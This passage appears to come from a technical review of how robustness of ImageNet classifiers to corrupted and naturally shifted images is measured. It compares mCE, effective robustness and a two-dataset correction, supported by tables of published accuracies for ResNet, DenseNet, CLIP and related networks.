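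Among the networks with clean errors between 22.9% and 25.8%, mCE ranges from 66.4 to 81.6, a spread of 15.2 points, while the line relating mCE to clean error predicts a spread of only 3.5. The correlation is still 0.92 after adding the DenseNets, ResNeXts, Multigrid and MSDNet to the original seven networks, because AlexNet and SqueezeNet extend the range so far that differences among the better networks barely affect it. A high correlation over such a wide range is therefore little help in predicting how mCE will differ between two networks that someone might be choosing between.

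Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested on this evidence that corruption robustness may measure progress in learning representations better than clean error does. However, averaging a ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each image lowered its mCE by no more than the gain in clean accuracy would suggest.

### Measuring the distance from a trend

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness, which compares a network with a fitted line. Taori, Dave and colleagues argue that clean accuracy is a confounder. A network that does better on shifted images (their term for any test images that differ systematically from the training images) may simply be a better network, so a robustness method should get credit only for the improvement that clean accuracy doesn't explain.

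1. Test a group of ordinary networks, trained without any robustness method, on both clean and shifted images.
2. Convert every accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the straightest lines.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the logit of shifted accuracy from the logit of clean accuracy.
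4. Put a new network's clean accuracy into the line and convert the result back into an accuracy. Call this $\beta$.
5. Subtract $\beta$ from the network's actual accuracy on the shifted images. The difference is its effective robustness.

In symbols, with $\text{acc}_1$ for clean and $\text{acc}_2$ for shifted accuracy,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Take a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, two of the augmentation methods from the earlier comparisons. It classifies 75.82% of clean images correctly and 58.29% of corrupted ones. The published accuracies of ten ordinary networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-11, VGG-19+BN, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two DenseNets and two ResNeXts) give the line

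$$\text{logit}(\text{corrupted}) = 1.282 \times \text{logit}(\text{clean}) - 1.745$$

The logit of 0.7582 is 1.143, so the line predicts a logit of −0.280, or 43.0% accuracy. The network's accuracy is 15.3 points higher. Taori and colleagues, who fitted their line to all of their ordinary networks instead of ten, put the network's effective robustness at 14.2 points.

The trend predicts that AlexNet will lose 37 points of accuracy on damaged images and ResNet-50 about 33. Both the predicted drop and the predicted share of accuracy retained vary between models. AlexNet's accuracy on damaged images is 2 points above its prediction and ResNet-50's is 2 points below, so this method, like relative mCE, does not show ResNet-50 to be more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest.

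The full study covered 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test settings. There were 78 ordinary networks, 86 that used some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than the standard set (these add up to 194). For corruptions, Taori and colleagues averaged plain accuracy over 38 settings, each with five severity levels, and used no baseline model. These settings are the nineteen ImageNet-C corruption types plus greyscale, most of them counted twice, once from the stored files and once generated in memory. The study's effective robustness values are therefore not transformed mCE scores, though both measures use mostly the same corruptions.

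Ordinary networks don't sit exactly on the line either. The ten-network line accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the networks' deviations from it range from −4.2 points for VGG-11 to +4.0 for DenseNet-161. Outside those ten, NASNet-mobile, a small network found by automated search, has nearly the same clean accuracy as VGG-19+BN (74.1% and 74.2%) but classifies 44.8% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 37.9% for VGG-19+BN. Differences between training runs cannot explain a gap that large, because four ordinary ResNet-50s in the study, each trained separately, all score between 41.6% and 42.1%.

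### Training methods that break the link

The table applies the ten-network line to versions of ResNet-50 in the same study. The accuracies are published and the other columns are arithmetic. "Gain over plain" is the change in corrupted accuracy from the ordinary ResNet-50, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness. (It has nothing to do with relative mCE.)

| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | Effective robustness | Gain over plain |
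|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 76.1 | 41.6 | 43.6 | −2.0 | – |
| FixRes | 79.0 | 43.3 | 48.8 | −5.6 | +1.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | 48.1 | −3.4 | +3.1 |
| Instagram images | 81.2 | 54.0 | 53.2 | +0.7 | +12.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 46.1 | +4.7 | +9.2 |
| Ordinary and restyled images | 74.6 | 47.9 | 41.0 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 44.5 | +9.4 | +12.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 43.0 | +15.3 | +16.7 |
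| Four of the test corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 38.0 | +13.8 | +10.2 |
| Adversarial images | 57.9 | 31.8 | 20.8 | +11.0 | −9.8 |

Training on Instagram images and using DeepAugment each raise accuracy on corrupted images by about 12 points. The network trained on Instagram images also gained 5 points on clean images, and the line relating clean to corrupted accuracy predicts nearly all of its improvement from that gain. The DeepAugment network gained only half a point on clean images, so its improvement on corrupted images could not have been predicted from clean accuracy.

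FixRes and CutMix depart from the trend in the other direction. FixRes corrects a mismatch between the sizes at which objects appear in training and in testing, and CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another. Both raise clean accuracy by more than 2 points but help much less on corrupted images than the trend predicts. Someone choosing between FixRes and AugMix by clean accuracy would pick FixRes, although its accuracy on corrupted images is 7.5 points lower.

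The last row shows a weakness of effective robustness. The adversarially trained network is 11 points above the line, but it classifies fewer images correctly than the plain ResNet-50, whether the images are clean or corrupted. Relative mCE has the same weakness. Taori and colleagues sensibly call a method useful only if it has both positive effective robustness and a positive gain over the plain network.

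Effective robustness also depends on a choice of reference networks, just as mCE depends on AlexNet. Taori and colleagues count FixRes networks as ordinarily trained, along with several EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, which improves robustness to corruptions. Including networks like these in the fit raises or lowers the line that every other network is compared with. The effect is probably small with 78 networks, since Taori and colleagues' values for two corruption-resistant ResNet-50s (14.2, and 13.3 for the one trained on four corruptions) are within about a point of the ten-network results.

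Clean error and mCE are also weakly related across other methods. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) collects published scores for methods that use a ResNet-50, and 13 of these methods have both a clean error and an mCE. The correlation between the two is 0.11, or 0.35 without one outlier whose clean error is far below the others. AutoAugment has a clean error of 22.8% and an mCE of 72.7, while RoHL, which discourages abrupt changes in the first layer's signals, has a clean error of 22.7% and an mCE of 47.9.

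These scores come from the methods' own papers, so some of the differences may come from the test images or the formula. Researchers also tend to publish a robustness method when it lowers mCE without hurting clean error, which narrows the range of clean errors and weakens any correlation with mCE. Neither problem could plausibly account for a difference of 25 points.

### Damaged images and new photographs

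If mCE measured some general kind of robustness, networks that do better on corrupted images than their clean accuracy predicts should also do better than predicted on new, unaltered photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this by correlating effective robustness to corruptions with effective robustness to a natural shift, across networks that used a robustness method or extra training data.

| Natural test set | Correlation with effective robustness to corruptions |
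|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (the original collection process repeated) | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 |

The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is about 15 points above the trend on corruptions but 0.08 points below it on ImageNetV2. The one trained on four of the test corruptions is 0.05 points above the ImageNetV2 trend. On ImageNet-R, however, the network with DeepAugment and AugMix is 10.2 points above the trend. The correlation for that test set also rises to 0.76 when only augmentation and similar methods are included. DeepAugment distorts images heavily, so it may help more with drawings and sculptures than with ordinary photographs.

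Laugros and colleagues found much higher correlations between corruption benchmarks and natural test sets, but they correlated accuracy drops without first removing the part predictable from clean accuracy.

The weak correlation with ImageNetV2 also needs careful interpretation, because the networks differ little in effective robustness on that test set. Nearly all fall between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and clean accuracy explains practically all of the variation among ordinary networks ($r^2 = 1.00$), which leaves little for corruption robustness to predict. No tested method helped much with ImageNetV2, so the result can't show whether a corruption score would have identified one that did.

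Individual corruption types differ more than the average suggests. For ImageNetV2, the correlation on the stored files is 0.56 for brightness and 0.08 for Gaussian noise. When the same corruptions are generated in memory, the correlations are 0.34 and −0.01. For the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, in-memory Gaussian blur and defocus blur have the highest correlations, 0.67 and 0.66, possibly because video frames are often blurred. Taori and colleagues caution against treating these correlations as causal, since the networks they trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

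They also say they don't want anyone to use the study as a reason to stop working on corruptions. That seems right, because an operator whose cameras produce noisy pictures needs to know how a network handles noise, whether or not the result carries over to ImageNetV2.

### Which clean images?

Effective robustness assumes that the clean test set resembles the images a network trained on. This holds for AlexNet and ResNet-50, which trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which trains a network to match web images with their captions. A network trained this way can classify an image without further training by choosing the class name that fits best.

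*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested both on ImageNetV2. The YFCC networks appear more robust when ImageNet is the clean test set, but the ImageNet networks appear more robust when the clean test set is made from YFCC. Each group does poorly on the clean images it didn't train on, so the line used to predict shifted accuracy from clean accuracy predicts too low a value, which the group easily exceeds.

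Their repair uses both clean test sets at once. Writing $x$ and $y$ for a network's accuracies on them, the prediction becomes

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from a fit to many networks. A plane replaces the line. To get enough networks with different mixtures of the two accuracies, Shi and colleagues also trained some on blends of the two datasets. They made the YFCC test set by matching captions to class names automatically.

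With the repair, the fit explains 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, up from 22%, among networks trained on ImageNet, on the web collection LAION, or on blends of the two. Averaged over four natural test sets, the LAION networks' effective robustness falls from 5.96 points to zero, and the ImageNet networks' rises from −5.05 to −0.02.

These averages partly reflect the method, because the plane was fitted to the same networks and has an extra weight that can absorb the difference between the groups. Networks left out of the fit are a better test. Ready-made CLIP networks trained on LAION beat the single-line prediction by 22.6 points on average and the plane by 1.3, although they still beat the plane by 7.5 on ImageNet-R. Most of the apparent advantage therefore comes from the choice of clean images.

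One could still object that a LAION photograph is itself a shifted image for a network trained on ImageNet, so controlling for accuracy on such photographs removes some of the robustness being measured. Shi and colleagues assume that the two clean sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted images, which is reasonable for sketches but less so for ImageNetV2. The method also requires knowing every network's training data, so it can't be used on networks whose developers keep that data private.

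Shi and colleagues tested only natural shifts, but the same problem should arise with ImageNet-C. If a CLIP network is more accurate on corrupted images than its ImageNet accuracy would predict, it may be robust, or ImageNet may be the wrong clean test for it. mCE avoids this problem because it doesn't adjust for clean accuracy, but it can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations either.

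The straight line isn't guaranteed for corruptions. Miller and colleagues (2021), who called the pattern "accuracy on the line", confirmed it for many shifts. Shi and colleagues note that it may not hold for some corruptions, and that in some other cases shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises. Results from the seven original networks suggest that pixelation is one of the doubtful corruptions, since it lies well off the line, while brightness and fog lie close to it.

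### Newer and larger networks

Wang and colleagues also ran their own tests, which avoids mixing scores from different papers. They measured 35 network designs trained on standard ImageNet, with AlexNet as the baseline throughout. Six of their convolutional networks (the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet) are listed below, with clean error calculated from the published accuracy.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
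|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 24.43 | 72.05 | 93.17 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 20.34 | 69.75 | 99.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.91 | 67.98 | 98.33 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.10 | 56.65 | 76.88 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 17.85 | 52.89 | 69.79 |
| ResNet-152 | 17.45 | 56.95 | 79.54 |

Clean error and mCE are still loosely linked in this table, with a correlation of 0.86, but the exceptions have changed. ResNeXt-50's mCE was 8.5 points below ResNet-50's in 2019 and is 1.8 points above it here. DenseNet-121 also had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 in 2019 and has a higher one here. The ResNet-50 in this table has a clean error 4 points lower than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, presumably because it was trained better, since the design is the same. ResNeXt-50's clean error also fell, by 2.6 points, but its mCE rose by 1.6.

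The 2019 finding that some designs have "superior representations" doesn't carry over from one set of trained networks to another. Taori and colleagues' results are more mixed. Their DenseNet-121 beats their ResNet-50 on corrupted images by 2 points despite a lower clean accuracy, as in 2019, but their ResNeXt-50 is within a point of the ten-network line. A training recipe can matter as much as the design, and clean error alone doesn't identify the recipe.

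Wang and colleagues found that mCE falls roughly in a straight line as networks grow to about 100 million parameters, and improves very little beyond that. Vision transformers have the three best mCEs. Size doesn't fully explain this, since MaxViT-B does better than ResNeXt-101, which has slightly more parameters.

Pre-training on bigger datasets gives less regular results. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of BiT, a family of large ResNets. A BiT-50 trained to imitate a bigger network had lower mCEs than one pre-trained on a larger dataset and then trained further on ImageNet. It also did at least as well as the much larger BiT-101 and BiT-152 pre-trained in that second way. Among vision transformers, the medium-sized ViT-B did best with the largest pre-training set, a combination of LAION-2B and part of the full ImageNet collection. ViT-L did best with a different set of 400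 million captioned images, and with that set it matched the still larger ViT-H.

Taori and colleagues' data contain a clearer comparison near the top of the accuracy range. A ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on a billion Instagram images and an EfficientNet-B8 trained only on ImageNet, with adversarial examples mixed in, both have a clean accuracy of 85.4%. The ResNeXt classifies 65.5% of corrupted images correctly and the EfficientNet 71.9%, a difference of 6.4 points that clean accuracy doesn't reveal.

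Wang and colleagues' survey covers work up to 2024, and networks since then have trained on ever larger web collections. It is less certain what a good mCE means for these networks, because such collections already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, as Li and colleagues argued when they built LAION-C.
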